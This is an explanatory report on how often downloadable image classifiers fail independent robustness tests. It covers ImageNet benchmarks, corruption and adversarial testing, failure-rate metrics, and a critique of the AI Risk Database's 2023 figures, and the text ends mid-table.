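# How often publicly available image classifiers fail independent robustness tests

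## What is tested, and what counts as a failure?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Trained classifiers can be downloaded free from model hubs, which are public websites or software libraries. A downloaded classifier may do well on clear, ordinary photographs but fail on blurred pictures, objects in unusual settings, or pictures altered on purpose to fool it, which are called adversarial attacks. Researchers call resistance to such changes robustness, and outsiders have measured it for hundreds of public classifiers. The reported failure rates vary widely and do not all measure the same thing. In the AI Risk Database, a public catalogue of test results from 2023, half of the classifiers tested failed about 40% of adversarial attacks, while academic studies have reported rates far below and far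 above that.

### What a hub supplies

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long calculation that turns the numbers making up an image into one score for each label on the list. The label with the highest score is the model's answer. Training adjusts the millions of numbers inside the calculation, called weights, until the answers on a large set of labelled images are mostly right. After training, the weights fit in a file that anyone can copy.

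According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, its hub hosts more than 3 million models of all kinds in version-controlled folders. The folder for an image classifier normally holds the weights, some configuration files (which specify the network's layout, the label names and the input image size) and a text file called the model card. In its guide *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks uploaders to describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation results. Uploaders write the card themselves, and results they enter in its header can appear in a box on the model's page, where visitors might easily mistake them for the hub's own measurements.

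Model cards are also optional, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a lesson for new uploaders. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 model folders on the hub in October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them. Of those cards, 15.4% had a section on evaluation, or about one in fifteen of all the models. Cards have since become more common, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share of models with one at 67%. It is not clear that evidence of testing has increased as much. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reviewed the cards of 500 models by hand and found that about 74% gave no information on evaluation. These surveys cover models of every kind, so the share for image classifiers may be different. Liang and colleagues also found that cards with results tend to give an average over a whole test set, which can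 hide systematic errors on particular groups of inputs.

In this report, a third-party test is any test run by someone other than the model's author. Auditors use the phrase more strictly. Under the convention that *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes, a company audits its own product (first party), a contractual partner audits it (second party), or an ostensibly independent body audits it, usually to standards set in advance (third party). Academics who download a model and try to break it do not conventionally count as auditors. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses a looser definition based on independence, and says outside testing has wider coverage and is free from conflicts of interest.

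Access is the main obstacle to independent testing of systems that a company keeps on its own servers, because developers decide who may examine a model and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. Anyone can test a downloadable classifier if they have the files, a suitable computer and labelled images.

### ImageNet-1k

Most of the tests use labelled images from ImageNet-1k, the dataset behind an annual image-recognition competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built it. They chose 1,000 categories, searched the internet for pictures of each in several languages, and paid workers on an online marketplace to check the pictures, with several workers voting on whether each one showed the right thing. The team then checked 1,500 of the competition's test images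 by hand and found five wrong labels.

The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (50 per category) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so robustness studies generally score models on the validation images. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images it labels correctly. Some studies use only a sample of the validation images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used 1,000, chosen at random.

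Some of the dataset's categories are very narrow, including 120 breeds of dog, and mistaking one terrier for another counts the same as mistaking a terrier for a bus. Each image also has only one official label, even if it shows several objects. The competition allowed for this by letting entrants submit a list of labels and scoring the best match, but robustness studies usually score only the model's top answer.

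### Corruption, unfamiliar pictures and attack

The mildest way to make the task harder is to degrade the images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions don't depend on the model being tested, so every classifier gets the same images.

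Simple transformations, such as rotating a picture a few degrees or shifting it sideways, count as corruptions if the tester chooses them without looking at how the model responds. If the tester instead tries many rotations and keeps one the model gets wrong, the test is an attack. Small movements can mislead a classifier, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a rotation or a shift alone did so.

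Tests of distribution shift measure how well a model classifies images that differ from those it trained on. Often these are new pictures. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs with randomly varied backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures in other styles, including art and cartoons, covering 200 of the ImageNet categories. Nobody has altered these images, and a person would easily recognise most of the objects. Liu and colleagues also count corruptions as an artificial form of distribution shift, so the distinction between the two varies between studies.

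An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a model mislabels it. The attacker searches for a change that works on that particular model and image. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption tests as measuring average-case performance and adversarial tests as measuring worst-case performance. If a model labels 60% of corrupted images correctly, a user can expect roughly that accuracy on a similar mixture of corrupted images. If it scores 60% under attack, then for each of the other 40% of images, either the model was already wrong or the attacker found at least one harmful change, possibly among a vast number of harmless ones. Ordinary camera noise might never produce that change.

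### The perturbation budget

An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. To learn anything about the model, the tester therefore has to cap the size of the change. This cap is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends that testers try an unlimited attack to check their own work, since an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time without a cap is probably faulty.

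The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255, a fraction that comes from how computers store pictures. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists ImageNet images as three channels of 8-bit whole numbers, so each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Software commonly rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, which turns four steps into 4/255, or about 1.6% of the full range. Under this budget, an attack may change a red value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124, and may change the green and blue values by the same amount. A person would struggle to see the difference, but the attack may change every pixel at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values.

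This kind of budget limits the largest change to any single value, called the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") norm. Other tests limit the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attack alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 limit different quantities, so comparing the two numbers does not show which budget is stricter.

The 4/255 convention is largely due to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers, most of them built to resist attack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) chose budgets that were already established in the literature and small enough that a picture's true label should stay the same. They also run the standard evaluation themselves, so the leaderboard is a test independent of the people who submit the models. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 robust ImageNet models on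 it at 4/255. Testing at a single budget shows how a model performs at only one size of change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for plotting performance over the whole range, from no change to large changes, to show how quickly it falls.

### What the attacker knows

The other condition on an attack is how much the attacker knows about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks on this basis. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the scores. A black-box attacker doesn't have these, but may send images to the model and study the scores or labels it returns, or may prepare adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope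 that they also fool the target.

Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access. By the guide's strictest definition, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and someone with only the weights would count as "gray-box", but calculating an attack requires only the weights and architecture. Hiding the model later offers little protection. If a company runs an unmodified public classifier behind a web page that returns only labels, anyone who guesses which classifier it is can download the same file, work out an attack on their own copy and upload the image.

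### From errors to percentages

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. A tester then attacks it, and it misclassifies 600 of those 800. The 200 images it originally got wrong stay wrong, so 200 are still labeled correctly. This result can be reported as several different percentages, all in common use.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
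| Robust accuracy | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Error under attack | 200 + 600 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 600 of 800 | 75% |
| Relative robustness | 20% ÷ 80% | 0.25 |

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack, and error under attack is the remainder. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 600 of those, its error under attack is 80%, which includes the 200 images it already had wrong. Attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it, counts only the images that the model originally labelled correctly, so in this example it is 75%. Relative robustness is accuracy on the altered images divided by clean accuracy, which here is 25%, so the two measures add up to 100%. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used relative robustness to compare 326 public ImageNet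 classifiers, and they applied the same division to corrupted images and unfamiliar ones.

Correcting for clean accuracy can make a worse model look more robust. Suppose a weaker classifier gets 500 of the 1,000 clean images right and keeps 200 of them under the same attack. Its robust accuracy is also 20%, but the attack success rate is only 60% and its relative robustness is 0.4, so it looks more robust than the other model on the last two measures. A user would gain nothing by choosing it, because it is worse on clean images and no better under attack.

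The same name can also refer to different measures. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines attack success rate as the share of all images whose predicted label changes under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. By this definition, the classifier in the table would have an attack success rate of at least 60%, and as much as 80% if the attack also changed its answer on every image it already mislabelled. The rate is guaranteed to equal the error under attack only if the model has perfect clean accuracy.

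To score a model on corrupted images, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide its errors on each type of corruption by those of AlexNet, an older classifier, and average the results. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.7, which means it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the images wrong.

All the attack figures also depend on how skilled the attacker is. Measuring true robust accuracy would require checking every permitted change to every image, which is infeasible for networks of any useful size, so testers run an attack and count the images it causes the network to misclassify. As Croce and colleagues point out, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and therefore a minimum for the error rate under attack. In the example, a better attack might cause errors on some of the 200 images still classified correctly, while the 600 that were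 already broken would still count as failures.

A test failure rate is the share of separate pass-or-fail tests that a model fails. It counts tests, whereas every measure in the table counts images, so a model that fails 4 of 10 tests scores 40% regardless of the share of images it got wrong within each. Suppose a model passes a test by labelling at least half of the altered images correctly. A classifier that labels 49% correctly on four of the tests and 90% on the other six has a failure rate of 40%. So does one that labels 0% correctly on four and 51% on six, though it gets far more images wrong. A third classifier, at 51% on all ten, has a failure rate of zero despite mislabelling almost half of the images. If the pass mark were 60%, the same answers would give that classifier a failure rate of 100%.

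## What did the AI Risk Database find?

The claim that half of public image classifiers fail about 40% of adversarial attacks comes from Robust Intelligence, a company that sells software for testing AI models. On 29 March 2023 it launched the AI Risk Database, a free website covering more than 170,000 models from the model hubs Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub. The company's launch post, *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023), said that companies were deploying downloaded models without checking them, and that developers with thousands of models to choose from often relied on reputation or the model author's own figures.

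Visitors can look up a model by name, web address or an identifier for an exact version. An entry can contain risk scores, reports of particular weaknesses, and a list of the model's files with warnings about code that might run when someone opens them. Only the risk scores and some of the reports concern how well a classifier labels images, so a model whose files contain no malicious code may still fail on blurred photographs.

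### How the company tested models

The tests needed suitable labelled images, so Robust Intelligence tested only models whose authors had named a dataset that the company could find. The company said the database held test results and risk scores for all 170,000 models, but many uploads name no dataset, and only some of the models are image classifiers. Scanning a file for suspicious code requires no dataset, so the figure of 170,000 may mostly reflect file scans.

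The dataset rule may also have skewed the results. Someone who names the training data is probably more careful than someone who uploads the weights without explanation, so the classifiers the company skipped could be worse than the ones it tested.

The company tested models for three kinds of risk. Tests of operational risk compared a model's performance on its training data with its performance on data held back from training, and measured the effect of small changes such as a horizontal flip or a shift in contrast. Tests of security risk used deliberate attacks, and tests of fairness risk used inputs representing different demographic groups.

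The company took its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library that supports most common machine-learning frameworks. The launch post gives Square Attack, which uses the scores a model returns, and HopSkipJump, which needs only the final label, as examples of suitable attacks. Both are black-box attacks, a lenient test for models whose weights are public. Some classifiers that passed might have failed against a white-box attack, which can use those weights.

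Each test was pass or fail. The company then scored each model's results against those of the other models it had tested, which it called "grading on a curve".

### The figures

Robust Intelligence reported that half of the image classifiers it tested failed 38% of the simple transformation tests, which included flips, contrast changes and defocus. Half failed 40% of the adversarial attacks. Half of the text models failed 14% of the adversarial transformations, such as typing errors, synonyms, and letters swapped for look-alike characters.

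Swapping a word for a synonym and searching for a harmful pattern of pixels are different tasks, and there is no common scale for their difficulty. These results therefore don't show that image classifiers are almost three times as fragile as text models.

The 38% deserves more attention than it got, because a user might reasonably expect a classifier to cope with a change of contrast, whereas researchers had known for years that deliberate attacks could defeat ordinary classifiers. SalesTechStar's *Robust Intelligence Releases the AI Risk Database to Evaluate Supply Chain Risk*, a reprinted press release, included the 40% and the 14% but left out the 38%. The 38% and 40% figures are also oddly close. An attacker who searches for a harmful change should do more damage than a random change of the same size, so the similarity probably comes from how the company set the tests, for example with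 large transformations, small attack budgets or different pass marks.

"Half of the models fail 40% of attacks" probably means that the median failure rate was 40%, so half of the models failed at least 40% of attacks and the rest failed 40% or less. Taken literally, it would mean that half of the models had exactly the same failure rate, which is very unlikely. The 38% is probably a median too.

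A median doesn't show how widely failure rates vary. The median for 101 classifiers would be 40% if each failed 40% of attacks, but also if fifty failed none, one failed 40% and fifty failed all of them. Someone choosing a classifier at random would face very different odds in these two cases. The median also counts every classifier equally, whether nobody uses it or it has been downloaded a million times. The classifiers in the worse half on transformations are not necessarily those in the worse half under attack.

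The 40% is probably a test failure rate, since the company based its scores on the "pass/fail rate of tests". If so, the share of mislabelled images is unknown. "40% of attacks" could also refer to attempts on individual images, in which case the figure would be close to an attack success rate.

The company also reported that three image classifiers with over 250,000 downloads were at or below the 36th percentile for overall risk score. A higher score presumably means a safer model, because the company listed this finding under a heading about significant vulnerabilities. If so, about 64% of the tested models scored better than the best of these three. Three text classifiers with over 75,000 downloads were at or below the 38th percentile for security.

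These examples show that a popular model can rank poorly, but not that popular models rank worse than others. By definition, about 36% of all tested models are at or below the 36th percentile. If the company had tested eight classifiers with over 250,000 downloads, and popularity had nothing to do with robustness, about three of them would rank that low by chance. The launch post does not give the number of classifiers tested with that many downloads.

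### Missing details

Other gaps in the launch post matter more. Robust Intelligence did not say how many classifiers it tested, and a median based on 20 models is much less reliable than one based on 2,000. It gave no pass mark, perturbation budgets or measure of the spread around the median. It also did not say how extensively the attacks searched for errors. A black-box attack that stops after 100 attempts will usually find fewer errors than one that continues to 10,000.

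The database used a selection of tests from the company's commercial software, so the software's manual gives some idea of what the transformation tests may have looked like. Robust Intelligence's *CV Tests* (2022) lists four groups of tests for image classifiers, covering abnormal inputs, data drift, performance on subsets, and transformations. None covers adversarial attacks, so the manual doesn't help explain the 40% figure. For transformations, Robust Intelligence's *Image Classification Testing Config* gives the default settings of eight tests, each run on a sample of 200 images.

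| Transformation | Default setting | Severity thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 19 × 19 pixel window, sigma 5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Colour jitter | 0.1 each for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Gaussian noise | sigma 0.03 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 |
| Vertical flip | none | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Horizontal flip | none | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Random pixels | probability 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
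| Contrast increase | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Contrast decrease | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

A model that fails three of eight tests has a failure rate of 37.5%, which rounds to 38%. This fits the idea that the database used these eight tests, but it could easily be a coincidence, since five failures out of thirteen also round to 38%. The launch post is some evidence against the idea, because it mentions a defocus test. Robust Intelligence's *Image Classification Tests* describes ten transformations, including added rain and snow, but none by that name. The company may have used "defocus" loosely to mean Gaussian blur, or it may have used different tests.

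The thresholds are harder to interpret, because the configuration file doesn't define what they measure. Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests* explains the general scheme with examples from tables of data. A test returns a pass, a failure, a warning or a skip, and each failure has a severity of low, medium or high. In one example, the software altered one column in ten rows, and the model's output changed by an average of 0.0056. This was below the first threshold of 0.05, so the model passed.

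If the image tests worked in the same way, a classifier could fail without mislabelling anything. Suppose blurring the images lowers its average score for the correct label from 0.90 to 0.75, but that label still ranks first every time. The average change of 0.15 would exceed the first threshold of 0.1, but it wouldn't affect a user who only needs the correct label.

The thresholds may instead apply to accuracy. Suppose a classifier fails if a transformation makes it mislabel at least 10% of the sample, or 20 of the 200 images. For a model whose true error rate is exactly 10%, the count would have a standard deviation of about four images (the square root of 200 × 0.1 × 0.9). The same model might mislabel 17 images in one sample and pass, then mislabel 23 in another and fail. Models close to the threshold would therefore pass or fail partly by luck.

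Fixed settings also make the tests harder for some classifiers than for others. A blur with a sigma of 5 pixels softens a photograph 224 pixels wide, but it wipes out most of the detail in a picture 32 pixels wide, a size used in several popular small datasets. A horizontal flip turns the letter "b" into a "d", so a letter classifier that correctly outputs "d" is marked wrong. A hub contains classifiers for letters, road signs and X-rays as well as for pets and furniture, so some of the 38% may come from tests that made no sense for the model.

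The code that the company later released does not appear to settle any of this. The repository's overview, MITRE ATLAS's *AI Risk Database*, lists folders for the database's structure, the scanners that read model repositories, the website, the server and some maintenance scripts, but does not mention a suite of tests for image classifiers. The project's developers demonstrated the database at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023. Chickowski's *AI Risk Database Tackles AI Supply Chain Risks* describes the new features they planned to show there but gives no thresholds or attack settings. An outsider therefore can't use these materials to repeat the 2023 tests or work out how much the 40% figure would change under a stricter pass mark.

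### The company's interest in the result

Robust Intelligence sold a remedy for the problem its database revealed. It built the tests from its own commercial product, and a high failure rate was good advertising for that product. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, listed JPMorgan Chase, Deloitte and the US Department of Defense among the company's customers. Robust Intelligence's *Privacy Policy* (2023) for the database allowed the company to use visitors' information to improve its marketing and to contact them about its products.

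The press release called the database "objectively independent from any of the public model repositories", which may well be true. The company was also independent of most of the authors whose models it tested, so its results count as third-party tests. But a tester that is independent of the repositories can still gain from bad results. In the launch post, Beat Buesser, who maintains the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, welcomed the project's use of the toolbox, but his praise is not an outside check of the numbers.

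None of this makes the figures false, and the company disclosed at least one finding that did not help its case. Its file scans found potentially dangerous code in dozens of repositories, but it reported that every case so far appeared to be harmless or intended for demonstration or research. The bigger problem is that the company chose the pass marks and could have produced almost any median by setting them differently.

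### What a relative score can tell a user

Scoring on a curve avoids part of this problem, because a strict pass mark lowers every model's results. Robust Intelligence described the scores as "a coarse ranking of model risk". If the company ran the same tests with the same images on two classifiers for the same task, a large gap between their scores is a reason to prefer the higher-scoring one. A low score is also a good reason to test a model further before using it.

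The ranking can't show whether any of the models is good enough. Even if every classifier for a task fails under attack, one of them will still rank first. A model's rank can also change when other models are added, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a classifier fails four of ten tests, and half of the 100 other models in the database fail more than that, so it ranks around the middle. If the company then adds 100 models that all fail fewer than four, the same classifier does better than only a quarter of the others.

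Small differences in rank probably mean very little. With eight tests, a model can have only nine possible failure rates, so hundreds of models would tie and one extra failure could move a model past a large group. Comparisons between tasks are also doubtful, because the company tested each model on a dataset that suited it, and a high-ranking model may have been tested on an easier task. Telling cats from dogs in blurred pictures, for example, is much easier than telling apart 120 breeds of dog.

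An absolute result would be more useful than a percentile for most purposes. If a user knew that a classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% under a stated amount of blur, they could decide whether 60% was acceptable. A user who knew only that it was in the 36th percentile could conclude only that other models scored better, some of them perhaps built for other tasks.

### What happened to the database

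By August 2023 the database covered more than 260,000 models, according to Robust Intelligence (2023). That month the company released an open-source version on GitHub and announced that it was working with MITRE. The long-term plan was to host the database alongside MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Hyrum Anderson, one of the database's creators, told Chickowski that the aim was a "VirusTotal for AI", referring to a website that checks suspicious files with dozens of antivirus programs and shares the results.

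The new work was mostly about software security. According to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, students at the university, supported by a gift from Robust Intelligence, collected models from Hugging Face and searched their source code for vulnerabilities. Their tool scans the GitHub repositories behind a model for previously reported flaws. This could protect a user's computer, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier mislabels pictures.

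Cisco, the networking company, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. The database's website was still online at MITRE in August 2026, and its front page, *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, still carried a promise of continuous updates with the latest models and vulnerabilities.

Other signs suggest that little has changed since 2023. The first of five "top risk reports" on the front page is about Falcon-40b-instruct, a language model from that year. The other four are Indiana University reports about code linked to an image generator and to three programs that control simulated robots or game characters. None of the five is about an image classifier. The first has five votes from users, the second has one and the rest have none, so the community meant to judge the reports seems to have been small. In February 2026 the site's privacy policy was still dated April 2023 and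 still named Robust Intelligence as the operator.

MITRE also appears to have turned to other work. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes dozens of additions to ATLAS, many about language models and AI agents, but doesn't mention the database. This doesn't prove the tests have stopped, but unless an entry has a later date, a user would be wise to treat a classifier's score as a 2023 result and check that it belongs to the version they plan to download.

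Some later projects have had similar aims for other kinds of model. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, launched a public scorecard, which *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) presented as a way for security teams to decide which language models to trust. The group has since extended it to AI agents and to the servers that connect models to outside tools. It also plans to let several partner organisations run their own tests under a shared method, which would make it easier to notice if one tester's pass marks were unusually strict. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) worked on a scale closer to that of the AI Risk Database and analysed nearly 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face. However, they studied the risks that developers write about, and developers can describe a risk that no one has measured.

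## How often do public classifiers fail on altered or unfamiliar images?

The AI Risk Database's 38% figure for simple transformations is the share of tests failed. Academic studies usually report the share of images mislabelled, which is easier to interpret. ResNet-50, one of the most widely used public classifiers, mislabels about 24% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, 37% of newer photographs of the same kind, and 61% of pictures with added blur, noise, bad weather or similar damage. The best of several hundred public models mislabels about 23% of the damaged pictures. Even strong models can mislabel more than two-thirds of pictures that show objects at odd angles against random backgrounds.

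### How ImageNet-C works

Most figures for corrupted images come from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich made from the ImageNet validation images. They applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, making 75 damaged copies of each image and 3.75 million in total.

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, faulty bits in a file |
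| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Bad focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Conditions outdoors, ice on the lens |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG | Poor lighting, enlargement, heavy compression |

The software varies the damage where it can, so each picture gets its own pattern of fog. It also saves every result as a lightly compressed JPEG, so a picture with added noise has slight compression damage too. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train models on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how well a model classifies pictures with damage that was not in its training data. It is hard to guarantee that such damage is new to recent models. A training set of hundreds of millions of web pictures probably includes many blurred and badly compressed ones.

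Some corruptions do more harm than others. Fog often hides an object, for instance, while extra brightness rarely does. This is why Hendrycks and Dietterich score each model against AlexNet. For each corruption *c*, they add up the model's error rates at the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total:

CE(*c*) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ is the model's error rate at the mildest severity and A₁ is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. Suppose a classifier's error rates in increasingly thick fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The totals are 235 and 395, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 235/395, or 59%.

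An mCE can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a very small network, misclassifies slightly fewer clean images than AlexNet (41.8% against 43.5%), but its mCE is 104.4, partly because it makes a third more errors than AlexNet on heavily compressed JPEGs. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is the average of corruption errors ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass. These numbers don't show which corruption causes ResNet-50 the most errors, because each is relative to AlexNet's error rate, which varies by corruption.

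Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated how much accuracy each model loses on corrupted images. They subtracted the model's clean error rate from each of its corrupted error rates, then divided by the same difference for AlexNet. On this measure, they found almost no progress between AlexNet and ResNet. Later figures from Hesse and colleagues help explain why. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 57% on clean images to about 19% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's falls from 76% to about 39%, so both lose 37 or 38 percentage points. ResNet-50 classifies twice as many corrupted images correctly, mainly because it is more accurate on clean images to begin with.

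### The two main studies

Hesse and colleagues scored their 326 models on nine measures. Three measure robustness to attacks, to corruptions and to unfamiliar kinds of picture. The others are clean accuracy, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, how evenly it performs across categories, how little it depends on backgrounds, how far it relies on shape rather than texture, and how many weights it has. They picked popular models, very accurate ones and some with unusual designs, all of them public and free for academic use. They ran most as published but trained a few themselves, mainly to fit self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled pictures, to the ImageNet categories.

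Liu and colleagues tested fewer models on more kinds of images. Their 2023 benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 models from eight network families, tested on ten sets of images. Some models are attack-resistant versions, several of which the team trained for the study. The results below exclude all the attack-resistant versions.

Both collections consist mostly of well-known research models, all sorting pictures into the same 1,000 categories. Neither is a random sample of a model hub, so an average over them describes the models researchers pay attention to. The typical upload on Hugging Face may well be worse, since its author probably had less data, less computing power and fewer outside users to find mistakes.

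### Results on corrupted images

Hesse and colleagues report corruption results as relative robustness. Multiplying this by clean accuracy gives the share of corrupted images a model labels correctly. For ResNet-50 this is 0.76 × 0.51, or about 39%, so it mislabels about 61%. The table gives the same calculation for other models in the study. Rounding in the published scores could shift the last column by about a percentage point.

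| Model | Clean accuracy | Relative robustness | Corrupted images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.57 | 0.34 | 81% |
| VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 61% |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 0.78 | 0.67 | 48% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 47% |
| CLIP, large | 0.76 | 0.76 | 42% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.82 | 0.80 | 34% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained | 0.87 | 0.81 | 30% |
| DINOv2, large | 0.87 | 0.88 | 23% |

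"Pre-trained" here means that ConvNeXt-L was trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million pictures, before it was trained on the usual 1,000 categories. CLIP and SigLIP 2 are vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text. They classify an image by finding the category name that fits it best, without training on ImageNet's labels. DINOv2 is a self-supervised model, and the version in the table has a final layer that sorts its output into the ImageNet categories. The study does not include its successor, DINOv3.

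Newer models are not always more robust. The base-size SigLIP 2, released in 2025, mislabels about as many corrupted images as ViT-B/16, a design several years older. The large version of SigLIP 2 does much better, but it has more than twice as many weights.

The results for ResNet-50 agree closely between studies. Liu and colleagues found an mCE of 76.7, the same as in 2019. The 61% also fits, since it is about 76% of AlexNet's 81%. The ImageNet-C column in ARES-Bench gives 100 minus the mCE, so that higher numbers are better, but the columns beside it give ordinary accuracies. ResNet-50's 23.3 in that column is therefore not the percentage of corrupted images it labels correctly.

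Across all 326 models, relative robustness ranges from 0.02 to 0.88. Excluding the top and bottom 10% of scores, Hesse and colleagues calculate a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The mean doesn't represent a typical model well because the scores fall into two groups. About 80 models score below 0.20, while most of the others score between 0.40 and 0.85. The median of the published scores is about 0.63. A classifier with that score and a clean accuracy of 80% would mislabel about half of the corrupted images.

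The very low scores should be treated with some caution because most belong to models trained with one of three recipes, called A1, A2 and A3. A ResNet-50 trained with A1 labels 80% of clean images correctly but apparently only about 4% of corrupted ones. Hesse and colleagues treat such results as real and suggest that the recipes fit a model too closely to ordinary pictures. They link this to long training, but the recipe with the shortest training has the lowest average score of the three.

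The study's scores for RegNet-Y, a network it tested in eight sizes with ordinary training, also raise doubts. Seven sizes score between 0.48 and 0.60, rising with size, but the 4gf model scores 0.02, while the next smaller size scores 0.55 and the next larger 0.57. A real weakness would be unlikely to affect only one size in the middle of the range. It seems more likely that the team loaded this model or prepared its images differently, and the same problem could have lowered other scores. Until someone repeats these tests, a score near zero is not enough reason to reject a model, but it would be sensible to try the model on a few blurred pictures.

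Even a reliable ImageNet-C score doesn't predict how often a classifier will fail in everyday use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy when each corruption appears as often as it does in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies for every camera, so ImageNet-C gives all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity equal weight, even though most people rarely photograph things through frosted glass. If 10% of a user's pictures resembled the ImageNet-C mixture and the rest were clean, ResNet-50 would mislabel about 28% of all the pictures, only four points more than if all were clean. The error rate could be far higher for a roadside camera in a foggy valley.

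The choice of severity matters less when comparing models. Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy at each of the five levels and found that the models ranked in much the same order at all of them. Someone who expects only mild blur can therefore still use the overall ranking, though the error rates will be too high.

### Small shifts and rotations

In 2018, Azulay and Weiss reported that moving a picture by a few pixels could change the label a network gives it, although a person would recognise the object just as easily. They traced much of the problem to the way convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, shrink an image as they process it. If one layer keeps only every second value, moving the picture by a single pixel changes which values it keeps, so later layers receive different numbers and the final label may change.

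Engstrom and colleagues (2019), whom Liu and colleagues cite, searched for the most damaging shifts and rotations of each picture, so their headline results describe a simple attack. A badly aimed camera moves the picture at random, which would do less harm.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second test set, ImageNet-P, turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of gradual change. In one sequence the picture slides from right to left, one pixel at a time. In others it rotates, tilts or brightens. For most sequences, the tester compares each frame with the one before and counts how often the model's label changes. If the label changes three times in a 31-frame sequence, the flip probability is three out of 30 comparisons, or 10%. As with corruptions, dividing by AlexNet's result adjusts the score for the difficulty of each change.

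The tested networks were surprisingly unstable, even though the changes to the images were not designed to fool them. The models that performed best on corrupted images were not always the most stable, so ImageNet-C does not measure this instability.

The flip probability measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that labels a terrier as a bus in all 31 frames gets a perfect score. The test doesn't require correct labels, so someone with a folder of unlabelled photographs can run it by shifting each picture a few pixels and counting how often the model's label changes. Frequent changes would be a good reason to distrust the model on those pictures, even if its published accuracy is high.

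### New photographs

ARES-Bench contains the widest range of unfamiliar images in these studies. The table shows the percentage of images that three of its models labelled correctly. ConvNeXt-L is again the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
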